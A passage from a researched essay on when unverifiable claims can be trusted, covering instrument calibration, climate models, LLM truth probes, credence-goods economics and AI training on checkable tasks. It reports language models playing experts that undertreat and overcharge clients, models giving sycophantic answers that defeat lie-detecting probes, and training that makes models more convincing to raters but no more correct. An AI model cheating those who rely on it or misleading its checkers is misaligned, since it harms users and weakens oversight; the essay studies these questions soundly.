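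Magnus thinks Kitcher's rule needs another condition, a positive reason to expect the method to keep working. People trusted the telescope in London because they had reason to think light behaves the same way in England, not just because nobody could name a difference. With an instrument, one such reason is that the same piece of glass does the same job in both places. Scientists can also extend trust in steps. Once they trust an optical microscope, they can use it to check an electron microscope where the two instruments' ranges overlap.

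Trusting an instrument doesn't require a correct theory of how it works. In the nineteenth century, Ernst Abbe changed the theory of the microscope by showing the importance of diffraction, the spreading of light as it passes an edge or through a gap. Scientists kept trusting the images because they could stain a cell or inject fluid into it and see the change they expected.

### Calibrating with a substitute

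Someone who builds an instrument to detect something new has to test it on a substitute. Around 1970, the physicist Joseph Weber reported detecting gravitational waves, ripples in space that Einstein's theory predicts. Six other experiments found nothing. The sociologist Harry Collins saw a circular problem, which he called the *experimenters' regress*. Physicists needed a working detector to find out whether waves were reaching the earth, but they couldn't tell whether a detector worked without knowing whether it should be detecting them.

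Weber's critics tried to break the circle by feeding pulses of known energy into their detectors. They could find these pulses in their own data, but neither they nor Weber could find them with Weber's method of analysis. Collins argues that this need not have settled the matter, because people could dispute whether the pulses resembled gravitational waves. In his view, Weber could have defended his results for longer if he had rejected the test.

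Allan Franklin, a physicist and philosopher, replies that the critics had much more evidence than the pulses alone. They had exchanged data and programs and found nothing when they applied Weber's method to their own data. A programming error had produced some of Weber's results, and he had once reported simultaneous signals in two detectors from recordings made four hours apart. Franklin adds in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Experiment in Physics* that the case is unusual, because in most experiments the substitute is clearly good enough.

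Collins is right that a calibration can't establish its own relevance, but people can often test a specific reason for doubting that relevance. Weber suggested that real gravitational waves produced longer pulses than expected, so his critics searched for long pulses and found none. Physicists first detected gravitational waves in 2015, with far more sensitive instruments.

Sometimes a second instrument can check the first. *Epistemology of Experimental Physics* recounts how Robert Boyle, the seventeenth-century chemist, put a piece of glowing veal in a vacuum pump to see whether it would stop shining without air. It hardly dimmed. Boyle suspected a leak, so he resealed the pump, added a pressure gauge and tried again, and this time the light faded. With the gauge, he could check whether the air had gone without assuming anything about the veal.

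### From rats to people

Medical researchers face a similar problem when they test chemicals on animals. In *Across the Boundaries* (2008), the philosopher Daniel Steel discusses aflatoxins, poisons that mould produces on crops. Aflatoxins cause cancer in rats but apparently not in mice, and nobody can ethically feed them to people to find out whether we respond like rats or like mice.

One way to extrapolate from rats to people is to assume that a result carries over unless there is a known reason why it wouldn't. Trott, in *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, a review of Steel's book, notes that this makes extrapolation easiest to justify when we know least, because we then know of the fewest differences between the species. Another way is to show that the same mechanism works in both. But if researchers already knew the whole mechanism in people, they wouldn't need to study rats, a problem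 Steel calls the *extrapolator's circle*.

His solution is to compare only the steps where a difference is likely and would matter. Rats, mice and people all begin to process aflatoxin in much the same way, but mice then neutralise the harmful product very effectively, while rats and people don't. Researchers also found the same kind of DNA damage in human cells in the laboratory as in rats. They concluded that the rat was the better guide. Suppose a scientist had thought it equally likely that people resemble rats or mice, and that these results were 90% likely if people resemble rats and 10% likely if they resemble mice. She should now be 90% confident that people resemble rats.

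This avoids the circle only because part of the new domain can be checked. Although researchers couldn't poison people, they could examine human cells. Trott points out that even this comparison is imperfect because cells in a dish may respond differently from those in a living animal.

Knowledge of a mechanism can also go out of date. Trott retells Steel's example of a Malaysian village where a government irrigation project let farmers grow two rice crops a year instead of one. At first nearly everyone gained. But landowners had to harvest quickly to plant the second crop, so they rented machines, and the poorer villagers lost wages. An economist who understood the old village perfectly could still have made a bad forecast, because the project changed how the village worked.

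### What the past says about the climate in 2100

Climate scientists have a long record of observations and understand much of the physics well, but they have to make projections for conditions that nobody has measured. They usually test a model by how well it fits past observations. The invented figures below show why a good fit may not be enough. Greenhouse gases heat the earth, while *aerosols*, small particles from sources such as coal smoke, mostly cool it. Heating and cooling are in watts per square metre.

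| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Heating from greenhouse gases so far | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Cooling from aerosols so far | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Warming per unit of net heating | 0.67°C | 1.0°C |
| Warming so far | 1.0°C | 1.0°C |
| Warming if gases add 5.0 and aerosols remove 0.5 | 3.0°C | 4.5°C |

Both models match the past exactly, because B's stronger cooling offsets its greater sensitivity. Their projections differ by 1.5°C for a future with more greenhouse gas and cleaner air. Real climate models have a similar problem. In 2007, the climate scientist Jeffrey Kiehl found that models with higher sensitivity tended to include less net heating during the twentieth century, which helped them all reproduce the same warming. Another climate scientist, Reto Knutti, reports that a model's present-day temperature has little correlation with the future warming it projects. Ranking models by how well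 they match today's temperatures would therefore do little to show which projection to believe.

Knowing how the climate works helps scientists choose between A and B. They can measure how much sunlight aerosols reflect without using either model. Some of the physics should apply in any climate. For example, air can hold about 7% more water vapour for each degree of warming, and there is no reason to expect that to change by 2100. Clouds are harder to model because most global models can't represent them individually. Instead, the models use approximate formulas that modellers have adjusted to fit today's climate, and these may work less well in a warmer one.

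Researchers can also treat one climate model's projection as the real future and test whether a method for weighting the other models predicts it. *Towards reliable projections of global mean surface temperature* (2021) notes that some methods pass this test, but also reports the objection that passing should give only limited confidence, because all models differ from the real climate and share limitations. The projection substitutes for the real future, as the pulses in Weber's detectors substituted for gravitational waves.

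The philosopher Wendy Parker argues that scientists should ask whether a model is adequate for a particular purpose, since a model can be good enough for projecting global temperature but too crude for projecting rainfall in one valley. In *Building Confidence in Climate Model Projections*, Baumberger, Knutti and Hirsch Hadorn (2017) consider three reasons to think a model is adequate: it fits the data, its results hold up across different models, and background knowledge supports it. They conclude that each reason adds support, but even all three together don't guarantee adequacy. In the example above, the fit to past warming rules out models that are badly wrong, and the physics helps to separate those that remain.

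### Can a record be enough?

Some philosophers think a good record can justify trust in an AI system that nobody understands. Alex John London argued in 2019 that medicine has long worked this way. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone discovered how it relieves pain. Medical theories are often incomplete or wrong, so London thinks careful tests of accuracy are a better guide than explanations.

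Plausible explanations have also led to deaths in medicine. After a heart attack, patients with irregular heartbeats are more likely to die, so doctors gave them drugs that suppressed the irregular beats. In a trial published in 1989, patients on two of these drugs died at more than twice the rate of those on a placebo.

Juan Durán and Nico Formanek defended a related view in 2018, called *computational reliabilism*. They argue that people can be justified in believing the result of a computation they can't follow if a reliable process produced it. Their evidence of reliability includes a history of successes and failures, but also tests of whether the program does what its designers intended, checks that small changes in the assumptions don't greatly change the results, and expert judgement. Much of this evidence is knowledge of how the source works, even if nobody can follow each step.

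A track record on its own can mislead once people act on the source's predictions. In 2015, Rich Caruana and colleagues recalled a 1990s project that trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die. One model learned that patients with asthma had a lower risk. This was true in the data because hospitals treated those patients more intensively. Suppose 5% of them died with intensive care and 20% would have died without it. A model that predicted a 5% risk would have an excellent record, but if a hospital sent these patients home because of that prediction, four times as many would die as the model predicted.

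The researchers noticed the problem because they could read the rules this model had learned. A neural network trained on the same data was more accurate, but they decided not to use it on patients because it might have learned similar patterns that nobody could see.

A good record is usually the better guide as long as the conditions that produced it continue. Someone whose headaches have responded to aspirin can reasonably take it for the next one without knowing how it works. When conditions change, a hearer needs a reason to expect the record to continue, and knowing what caused the past successes often provides one. But that knowledge also needs testing, as the heart drugs show.

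### Judging the answer or the process

Joe Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025) distinguishes evaluating an output from evaluating the process that produced it. To check whether a string theory textbook is accurate, a reader can evaluate the output by reading it and trying to follow the physics. Most people can't do that and can only evaluate the process, by looking into the authors' reputations and the peer review.

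In practice, the two kinds of knowledge depend on each other. Carlsmith gives the example of a detective who believes Bob's alibi because it is detailed and consistent. This is good evidence only if Bob would find it hard to invent such a story. Suppose an innocent man would give an alibi this good 80% of the time and an ordinary liar 10% of the time. The alibi then multiplies the odds of innocence by eight. If Bob lies so well that he could also give one this good 80% of the time, the alibi leaves the odds unchanged.

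Carlsmith applies this to AI systems that do research. Where people can't judge the output well, they have to ask how the AI will generalise from tasks they can judge. One kind of evidence is behavioural. For example, Hase and colleagues and Kordi and colleagues tested whether training on easy questions carries over to hard ones. Success on questions people can mark would be some evidence about harder ones they can't, but the next step up in difficulty may be different. Carlsmith also warns that such experiments don't work on an AI that is deliberately manipulating the results.

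The other kind of evidence comes from inside the model. With good enough tools, people might be able to tell that an AI was trying its best, even if they couldn't judge its output. The AI could still make honest mistakes.

### Reading truth from inside a model

Researchers have tried to build such a tool by training *truth probes*. A language model processes text in a series of layers, each of which represents it as a long list of numbers called *activations*. A probe is a simple classifier that takes these numbers as input. Researchers give the model statements they know to be true or false, record its activations, and find the weights that best separate the two groups. A typical probe then estimates:

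chance that a statement is true = 1 / (1 + e^(−w·h))

Here *h* is the list of activations and *w·h* is the sum of the activations, each multiplied by its weight. If the probe also works on statements nobody can check, it could show whether the model represents them as true, without relying on the model's output.

Between 2022 and 2024, several teams found that probes could separate true from false statements and often worked on new topics. But some probes failed when the statements contained the word "not".

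In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) scored each probe by the chance that it would rate a random true statement above a random false one, so 0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect and 0 is perfectly backwards. In Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, probes trained on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" were almost perfect on similar statements from the fourth layer on. But on negated statements, probes from layers 4 to 10 scored close to 0. This would happen if a probe detected that Paris and France go together but ignored the "not". Probes from the middle layers scored well on both kinds of statement.

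The probes did worse on harder statements. A probe trained on statements about how many of two cities are in a country scored only 0.57 when the list had five cities. A probe trained on the longer lists scored 0.82, so the activations contained usable information that the first probe missed. Probes trained on one-step sums did much worse on sums with two or three steps. Poulis and colleagues didn't test whether the models could do the sums, so some of these failures may have happened because the models didn't know the answers. They also tested only small models.

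Magnus could defend trusting the telescope by saying that the same glass does the same job on earth and in the sky. These results weaken that argument when it is applied to probes. In Llama, information about whether a simple fact is true appeared in early layers, while information about whether a sum is correct appeared in much later ones. A probe that works on facts may therefore read a different part of the model's computation from the one that matters for sums.

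Comparisons with simpler methods show that some of the transfer between topics is real. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) re-examined published probes alongside a classifier that saw only the wording of each statement. Probes trained on statements about which of two numbers is larger or smaller correctly classified 97% of Spanish–English translations, compared with 49% for the wording classifier. But when the researchers trained probes only on "larger than" statements and tested them on "smaller than" ones, the probe for a 13-billion-parameter model was right only 7% of the time. The probe for a model five times larger was right 55% of the time, barely better than guessing.

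Evidence on more varied questions is mixed. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found that probes trained on simple facts did better on a benchmark of exam questions than probes trained on the exam questions. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) found that probes did not transfer between markedly different tasks.

A probe can transfer perfectly to new subjects without having learned to detect lies. *Rift* (2026) trained probes to detect lies told by a very small model, each on a single subject (geography, science or history), and every probe worked perfectly on the other two. But the lies followed a common template, and the paper warns that the probes may have learned to recognise the template.

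A probe may also detect something that usually accompanies truth. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) points out that if researchers train a probe only on cases where the model answers truthfully, the correct answer and the model's answer are always the same, so the training can't show which one the probe has learned to detect. Adding cases where the model gives a false answer can separate the two. Separating truth from popular opinion is harder, because researchers choose training statements whose truth is widely accepted. On a question such as whether lobsters are conscious, a probe that detects popular opinion could give a confident answer that doesn't depend on whether they are.

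Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, trained probes on five kinds of truth, from facts about nature to facts about fictional characters, in a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B. Probes trained on any one kind worked well on the others, but they scored only about 0.55 when the model changed its answer to agree with a user who claimed to be an expert. This is a serious weakness, because people would most want a lie detector when a model might be telling them what they want to hear. The later training that turns a raw language model into a chatbot seems to have made this weakness worse. Probes scored 0.74 on the same kind of lie in the raw model and 0.62 in the chatbot.

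A probe trained on every kind of statement did well on all of them, including lies told to please users. Ying and colleagues could also predict almost perfectly whether a probe trained on one kind of statement would work on a second kind, by measuring how closely its weights matched those of a probe trained on the second kind. But both methods require labelled examples of the second kind. This is Steel's circle again, since researchers don't have labels for unverifiable claims.

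She can still look for failures where they are most likely, roughly as Steel recommends. She could train the probe on many kinds of checkable claim, hold out the kinds that seem most different, such as long calculations and flattering answers, and then test it on those. If it fails, she has good reason not to rely on it for unverifiable claims. If it succeeds, she still has to judge whether unverifiable claims differ from the training examples in some way that none of the held-out claims did.

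## What do advisers do when their clients cannot check them?

A telescope can mislead its user, but an adviser can also profit from misleading a client. A mechanic who knows that a car needs only a cheap seal may earn more by telling the owner to replace the gearbox. The car will work either way, so the owner will probably never learn that the seal would have been enough.

The economists Michael Darby and Edi Karni introduced the term *credence good* in 1973 for goods and services whose buyers can't tell, even afterwards, whether they got what they needed. Buyers can judge clothes before paying for them and wine once they have drunk it, but they have to take a diagnosis on trust. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) gives repairs, medical treatment and taxi rides in an unknown city as examples. Some economists also use the term for goods such as organic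 food, whose buyers know what they want but can't tell whether they got it.

An expert can cheat a client in three ways. *Overtreatment* is doing more than the client needs, *undertreatment* is doing too little to solve the problem, and *overcharging* is billing for work the expert didn't do. A client may notice undertreatment because his car still won't start, and he may notice overcharging if he can inspect the work. Overtreatment is the hardest to detect because it solves the problem. A mechanic who replaces every customer's gearbox has a perfect record of fixing cars, but that record is no evidence that any of the gearboxes needed replacing.

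Dulleck and colleagues cite a US survey's estimate that more than half of car repairs were unnecessary. They also cite a Swiss study in which ordinary people were a third more likely than doctors and their relatives to have one of seven major operations. Surgeons may recommend fewer needless operations to patients who can question them, but doctors and their families may also be more reluctant to have surgery.

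### Prices that remove the reason to lie

In the standard model, a client has either a big problem or a small one, with equal probability, and doesn't know which. Solving it is worth 10 to him. The expert can diagnose the problem at no cost. Her big treatment costs her 6 and solves either problem. Her small treatment costs her 2 and solves only the small one. She posts a whole-number price for each treatment, and the client then decides whether to come to her or stay away and keep 1.6.

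Honest treatment would cost the expert 4 on average, so each visit would create a gain of 6 for the two to share. But if the client can't see which treatment he gets, the expert earns most by always giving the small treatment and charging for the big one. The client's even chance of a solution is worth 5 to him on average, so he should stay away if the price of the big treatment is more than 3. At a price of 3, he gains 2 and the expert gains 1. Half of the possible gain is lost because nobody solves the big problems.

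Now suppose the client can verify which treatment he received but not whether he needed it. The expert has to charge for the treatment she provided, so she will prefer whichever one earns her more.

| Price of big treatment | Price of small treatment | Expert's profit on big | Expert's profit on small | What a selfish expert does | Client's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 6 | 2 | 4 | Always gives the small one | −1 |
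| 9 | 4 | 3 | 2 | Always gives the big one | 1 |
| 7 | 3 | 1 | 1 | Gives the one he needs | 5 |

An expert who charges 7 for the big treatment and 3 for the small one earns 1 from either, and so gains nothing by misdiagnosing the problem. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026) shows why competition should lead experts to these prices. To earn 1 per client, an expert who always gave the big treatment would have to charge 7, leaving the client a gain of 3, and one who always gave the small treatment would have to charge 3, leaving a gain of 2. Neither could attract clients away from an expert who charged 7 and 3 and gave the treatment each client needed, because those clients would gain 5. An expert with no competitors could charge 10 and 6 and still have no reason to lie, because the prices would still differ by 4, the same as the costs.

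The client doesn't need a track record to tell whether the expert would profit from misleading him. He only needs to know the price list and the costs. But equal profits only remove a reason to lie, so the model assumes that an expert with nothing to gain from lying will be honest. It also assumes that diagnosis takes no effort. If a diagnosis took half a unit of effort, the expert could avoid it by guessing and still earn 1 from either treatment.

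*Liability*, a rule that the expert must solve the client's problem, should in theory work equally well. A selfish expert would give the right treatment and always charge the big price. Competition should lower that price to 5, which again leaves the client with a gain of 5 and the expert with 1. She would still lie about what she had done, but the client would get what he needed.

### What happened in the laboratory

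Dulleck and colleagues tested these predictions with 936 students, who played for money in groups of four experts and four clients for 16 rounds. The researchers varied whether experts had to solve the problem, whether experts had to charge for the treatment they actually gave, whether clients could recognise experts from earlier rounds, and whether clients could choose among experts. The table shows the results when clients could neither recognise experts nor choose among them. Efficiency is the share of the possible gains from trade that the group achieved.

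| | No protection | Verifiable treatment | Liability | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clients who came to an expert | 45% | 50% | 82% | 82% |
| Big problems that got the small treatment | 53% | 60% | Impossible | Impossible |
| Efficiency | 18% | 16% | 84% | 81% |

Liability worked about as well as the theory predicted, but verifiability hardly helped. One reason is that when clients could verify the treatment, experts posted prices that made the two treatments equally profitable only about 4% of the time. The most common prices were 8 and 6, which would give the expert and the client 3 each on average if the expert were honest. But at those prices, the expert earns 4 for the small treatment and only 2 for the big one.

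Even when experts earned the same profit from either treatment, by charging 8 for the big one and 4 for the small one, they gave the big treatment to 38% of the clients who needed only the small one. Dulleck and colleagues attribute this to a dislike of inequality. At those prices, the small treatment gives the expert 2 and the client 6, while the big treatment gives them 2 each, so an expert who resented the client's larger gain could remove it without losing money. Few experts chose such prices, so the 38% is a rough figure, but a client still shouldn't assume that advice is good merely because the adviser has no financial motive to give bad advice.

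Even when clients had no protection and experts had an incentive to cheat, 27% of experts gave the right treatment in all 16 rounds. A similar share always gave the small treatment and charged for the big one. We can therefore infer little about any particular expert from the average rate of fraud.

A client could learn about an expert's honesty from how often she solves his problems. Suppose he thinks she is equally likely to be always honest or to be a cheat who always gives the small treatment. The honest expert solves every problem and the cheat solves half of them, so one solved problem raises the chance that she is honest from 50% to 67%, and five in a row raise it to 97%. But if the cheat always gives the big treatment, she also solves every problem, and the chance stays at 50% however often he visits her.

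In the experiment, clients who could recognise experts came 63% of the time, up from 45%. Overcharging fell from 88% to 62%, but undertreatment hardly changed. Clients in this condition remembered only their own dealings with each expert, so a public record might have had a larger effect. Dulleck and colleagues suggest that a chance to build a reputation may even harm clients by making them too trusting.

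Letting clients choose among experts lowered prices by about two units and attracted 73% of clients, but experts undertreated 73% of the big problems. Clients could find the cheapest expert by comparing price lists, but they couldn't tell from the lists which experts were honest.

Liability has limits outside the laboratory. Kerschbamer and Sutter (2017), in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, point out that a court can't easily verify whether a treatment has cured a patient's headache, and that a car may break down for an unrelated reason soon after a good repair. Because liability holds the expert to a result, it also can't help with claims whose outcome nobody ever observes.

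### What the passenger can check

Kerschbamer, Sutter and two colleagues also tested taxi drivers in Athens. Three undercover passengers took taxis one after another from the same stand to the same destination. The first gave only the destination, in Greek. The second also spoke Greek, but asked whether the driver knew the place and said that he himself was not familiar with the city. The third said the same in English.

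Taxi fares follow the same rules all over Greece, so a driver could expect the second passenger to know the fare rules but not the route, and the third to know neither. Each passenger carried a GPS device, which let the researchers work out the right fare for the driver's route and compare it with what he charged.

The researchers made 348 trips on 16 routes. Drivers took out-of-town passengers, both Greek and English speakers, on longer routes than they took locals, and the detours made up about 5% of the distance. The detours did not differ significantly between the two groups, but drivers overcharged the English speakers on 23% of rides and the Greek speakers on only 6%. Drivers seem to have judged the route and the fare separately, and cheated more on whichever one the passenger was less able to check.

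Drivers still charged foreigners correctly on 77% of rides, even though they would have kept any extra money and were unlikely to meet the same passenger again in a city with about 14,000 taxi drivers.

She would also have been wrong to rely on the experience of Greek friends, who paid the right fare 94% of the time. If the two groups had similar drivers, at least 17% of the drivers (23 minus 6) would have overcharged a foreigner but not a Greek speaker. Such a driver might never have overcharged a passenger who knew the fares.

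The drivers may have treated the groups differently for other reasons, such as believing that foreigners were richer or caring less about them. Comparing the two out-of-town passengers doesn't rule out these explanations for overcharging, because the passengers differed in nationality as well as in what they probably knew about fares. A Greek speaker who admitted not knowing the fare rules would have made a cleaner test.

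This dishonesty cost passengers little. Overcharging added about €3 to a fare when it happened, or roughly 70 cents per ride averaged over all foreign passengers, and detours cost less than €1 on average. Drivers who did not cheat for €3 might still cheat for a larger sum.

### Two kinds of claim on one tax return

Tax returns allow a closer comparison, because on a single form the same person makes some claims that the tax authority can easily check and others that it can't. An employer tells the authority what it paid someone, so the authority can compare that figure with the one on the person's return. If the same person also earns cash by repairing bicycles, the authority may have only his word for how much.

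*Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011) studied a representative sample of more than 40,000 income tax filers in Denmark. In the first year, tax officials thoroughly audited a randomly chosen half of them and did not audit the other half. The next year, they sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen people in both halves.

The first audits found almost no evasion on income that third parties, such as employers, had reported to the authorities, but substantial evasion on income that only the filers reported. Overall evasion was modest because third parties report most income in Denmark.

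People can hide little of their income overall but much of the income that no third party reports. Suppose third parties report 95% of a country's income, and people hide none of that but hide 40% of the rest. They then hide only 2% of all income. An official would be wrong to infer from this that people declare 98% of income that no third party reports, such as money from repairing bicycles, because they declare only 60% of it.

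This is the closest test available of whether honesty on checkable claims carries over to other claims. In most settings, nobody finds out how many of the unchecked claims were false, but these audits checked a random sample of people, including income that the authorities would normally have had to take on trust. Both kinds of claim are also about how much money someone received, which people usually know, so differences in difficulty or competence are less likely to explain the result than they would be for a doctor or a language model.

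The letters provide even stronger evidence, because they changed how likely people thought an audit was but not how much they had earned or what third parties had reported. Kleven and colleagues found that the letters and the previous year's audits significantly increased the self-reported income people declared. They had no effect on income that third parties reported, where there was almost no cheating left to deter. People must therefore have known about at least some of the missing income, or could have found it by taking more care.

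In the terms of the study's title, Danes seem to be mostly unable, rather than unwilling, to cheat on income that third parties report. A correct claim about wages is therefore almost no evidence of honesty. Because employers have already reported the figures, people who would hide any income they could will declare their wages just as correctly as people who would never hide any.

Kleven and colleagues also looked at whether people cheat more when they have more to gain. Denmark taxes income above certain thresholds at a higher rate, so people just above a threshold save more by hiding the same amount than people just below it. Higher rates increased evasion on self-reported income, but the effect was small compared with legal tax avoidance. Whether anyone else had reported the income seems to have mattered much more than the tax rate.

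Auditors can miss cash that left no trace, so the true rate of evasion on self-reported income may be higher than the rate they found. They may also have trouble telling a lie from a mistake. People with self-reported income may differ from those who have only wages, although such differences can't explain the effect of letters that officials sent at random. The result also concerns people who save money by understating their income, so it is weaker evidence about a source with no stake in the answer, such as a weather service.

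The letters show that people can become more honest about claims nobody has checked yet if they think somebody might check them. Audits are designed around this effect.

### Language models as experts

Companies already use language models to give customers financial, medical and tax advice. To see how such models behave when they know more than their clients, Erlei and Meub had OpenAI's GPT-5.1 play both the experts and the clients in the laboratory market described above. They gave some experts no goal and told others to maximise their own payoff, to care only about fairness between themselves and the client, or to maximise the total payoff of both.

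In one-round markets that gave clients no protection, experts with no stated goal and experts who maximised their own payoff always chose the small treatment and the big price. The AI clients stayed away from both kinds of expert. When the market lasted 16 rounds, prices fell and most clients came, but the fraud continued. The table compares these longer markets with human markets in which clients could choose among experts but not recognise them.

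| Experts | Big problems undertreated | Overcharging |
|---|---|---|
| People | 73% | 79% |
| GPT-5.1, no stated goal | Nearly 100% | 62% |
| GPT-5.1, own payoff | 100% | 99% |
| GPT-5.1, fairness | 2% | 4% |
| GPT-5.1, total payoff | 6% | 7% |

The clients did little to discourage fraud. They went to an expert if the prices were low enough, and ignored which treatment earned the expert more. Undertreatment by experts with no stated goal fell only to 87% when clients could recognise experts from earlier rounds.

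The instructions about fairness and total payoff nearly eliminated these two kinds of fraud but had side effects. Experts given the fairness instruction often gave the big treatment to clients with small problems, perhaps because this evened out the gains, as it did for the students who charged 8 and 4. Experts told to maximise the total payoff set their prices so low that they lost money on average, which no company could afford for long.

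*From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (Erlei, 2025) ran similar one-round markets with an older model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The model also cheated when it had no stated goal, and the effect of other goals depended on the rules of the market. When clients could verify the treatment, the model with a fairness goal still undertreated about half of the big problems. Under liability, it charged the honest price 98% of the time, but the model with the goal of maximising the total payoff overcharged 92% of the time. Overcharging moves money from the client to the expert without changing the total, so that goal gave the model no reason to avoid it. Someone who had seen the model behave honestly in one market could easily have mispredicted its behaviour in the next, even though its instructions were the same.

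Erlei also had people play the clients. In one version, he told the model to maximise the expert's earnings and gave it data on 300 choices by human clients. When clients could verify the treatment, the model charged 8 and 4, which made the two treatments equally profitable. About 67% of clients came, compared with 66% for human experts. The model then gave every client the small treatment, though it gained nothing from this. Clients who expected honest treatment at those prices could hope to gain 4 on average, but they gained 1, less than the 1.6 they would have kept by staying away.

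Those clients understood the model's incentives but mispredicted its behavior. The same reasoning would have worked better with the human experts in Erlei's study, most of whom were honest even when cheating paid. Only about 30% of the experts planned to cheat any of their four clients.

It is unclear how far these results apply to the assistants that companies use, because the models were instructed to pretend to be participants, stay in character and find a strategy for the game. A model may cheat in such a game, as an honest person may bluff at poker, and still give real customers good advice. This objection is weaker for Erlei's version with human clients, because he told the model that its choices would affect real people's earnings. But he also told it to care only about the expert's payoff, so its behaviour there is not evidence of what it would do by default.

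The number of simulations can also make the results seem more general than they are. Erlei and Meub ran 600 one-round markets, but every expert was a copy of the same model with one of four goals. Other instructions, or the much more capable models that both companies have since released, might produce different behaviour.

The simulations are more informative about what instructions can do. A single sentence that the client couldn't see changed GPT-5.1 from an expert that almost always undertreated big problems into one that almost never did. So if a bank and a consumer charity build assistants on the same model, a good record at the charity is weak evidence about the bank's assistant. In another of Erlei's experiments, human experts could hand their decisions to the model and choose its goal. Markets became much more efficient when clients could see the chosen goal, but the improvement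 disappeared when they couldn't. Outside the laboratory, clients would also need some assurance that the company had given the model the goal it disclosed.

Researchers could test a deployed assistant the way they tested taxi drivers in Athens. They could send a garage's chatbot pairs of customers who describe the same fault, with only one mentioning that they are a trained mechanic, and see whether it recommends more expensive repairs to the customer who doesn't. A consistent difference would be evidence that its advice depends on what the customer can check. Even identical recommendations could be more expensive than necessary, so an independent mechanic would also have to inspect the car.

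## Can training make an AI accurate only where it is checked?

An AI can be accurate on claims that people check and less accurate on the rest simply because its training rewarded answers for passing a check. It need not intend to deceive, unlike a dishonest adviser who cheats for profit where clients can't check.

Developers do much of this training with *reinforcement learning*. The model attempts a task many times, a *grader* scores each attempt, and the training program adjusts the model's weights so that high-scoring attempts become more likely. The grader may be a person, another AI model, or a program that runs the model's code. The scores push the model towards more accurate answers only if the grader can tell right answers from wrong ones.

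In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025), the AI researcher Jason Wei argued that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train an AI to do it. Training is easier when people agree on what counts as a good solution, and when a grader can check each solution within seconds and check many at once. The check should also track quality closely and show which of two solutions is better. Sudoku puzzles meet most of these conditions, while new diets meet hardly any, since it takes years to find out whether a diet is good for people.

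Wei supports his law by pointing out that most AI benchmarks are easy to verify and that AI has solved most of them. But he also says that benchmarks without most of these properties would struggle to become popular. If nearly all benchmarks are easy to verify, nearly all the solved ones will be too, whether or not verifiability helps. How training works is a better reason to believe him. In a passage quoted by Willison (2025), Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, says that training depends on how much an AI can practise. Practice requires a task that the model can restart, attempt many times and get a score for.

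Suppose a model is right 60% of the time on both verifiable and unverifiable questions. Training on the verifiable ones raises its accuracy to 95% on those and, because some of the skill carries over, to 70% on the unverifiable ones. The model has improved on both, but its accuracy on verifiable questions, which used to match its accuracy on unverifiable ones, is now 25 points higher. Users who had learned to rely on its verifiable record would judge its reliability on unverifiable questions less accurately than they did before the training.

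Recent tests fit this pattern. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. When they had leading AI agents do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers firmly rejected the resulting papers. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) tested models for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities were still improving exponentially. But when models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

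These tasks differ from coding in more than how easy they are to check. Designing a useful evaluation may be harder than fixing a bug, so the results are consistent with Wei's explanation but also with others. They also don't show that the gap is growing, which would take repeated tests like those Kapoor and colleagues plan to run. And people could judge the work in every case, so these tasks can be checked, though doing so takes a lot of effort.

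### Rewarding answers that look right

Developers also train models on questions whose answers no program can check, often by rewarding answers that people approve of. Suppose a model can answer history questions in two styles. Its cautious answers are right 70% of the time and its confident ones 60%. Raters who don't know the subject approve 60% of the cautious answers and 80% of the confident ones. Training will make the confident style more common, so approval will rise towards 80% while accuracy falls towards 60%. This would happen even if the model could not distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones.

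Jiaxin Wen, Ruiqi Zhong and colleagues found something similar in 2024 with models much weaker than today's. They trained models on human approval to answer questions about long texts and to write programs, then gave people a few minutes to judge each result. The training made the models better at convincing people but not at being correct. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24 percentage points on the reading task and 18 points on the programming task. People with more time might have caught more errors.

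Training of this kind can also spoil the correction for imperfect checkers described earlier. Suppose a model is right half the time, both before and after training, and the same people check its answers each time. They accept 90% of right answers throughout, but the share of wrong answers they accept rises from 40% to 64% because the model has learned to make the kinds of mistake they miss. The pass rate then rises from 65% to 77%. A developer who measured the checkers before training and uses those figures afterwards will estimate the model's accuracy at (0.77 − 0.40)/(0.90 − 0.40), or 74%, when it is still 50%.

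### Passing the tests and doing the job

A pleasing style is less likely to earn marks from an automatic grader than from a person, but the grader may test only part of what people want. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source software projects. A model writes a change to the code, and a program runs tests to see whether it works.

In a comparison published in March 2026, four maintainers of three of these projects reviewed 296 changes by five AI models, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted, and approved only 68% of those, which shows how much such judgements vary. Even after an adjustment for this, they would have rejected roughly half of the AI changes that passed the tests.

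Some of these changes failed to fix the problem or broke other parts of the program. Others worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions, so not every rejected change was incorrect. The models had only one attempt, whereas a human programmer would normally get comments and try again. Better instructions or a second attempt might have closed much of the gap.

In a smaller comparison in 2025, one model attempted 18 longer tasks. Its code passed the tests on 38% of them, but none of it could be used without more work.

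Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI points out that programmers often write them to confirm one particular fix, so they may reject other solutions that work. In the 2026 comparison, however, the maintainers reviewed some of the failed changes, which covered 27 problems, and found a valid solution to only one of those problems.

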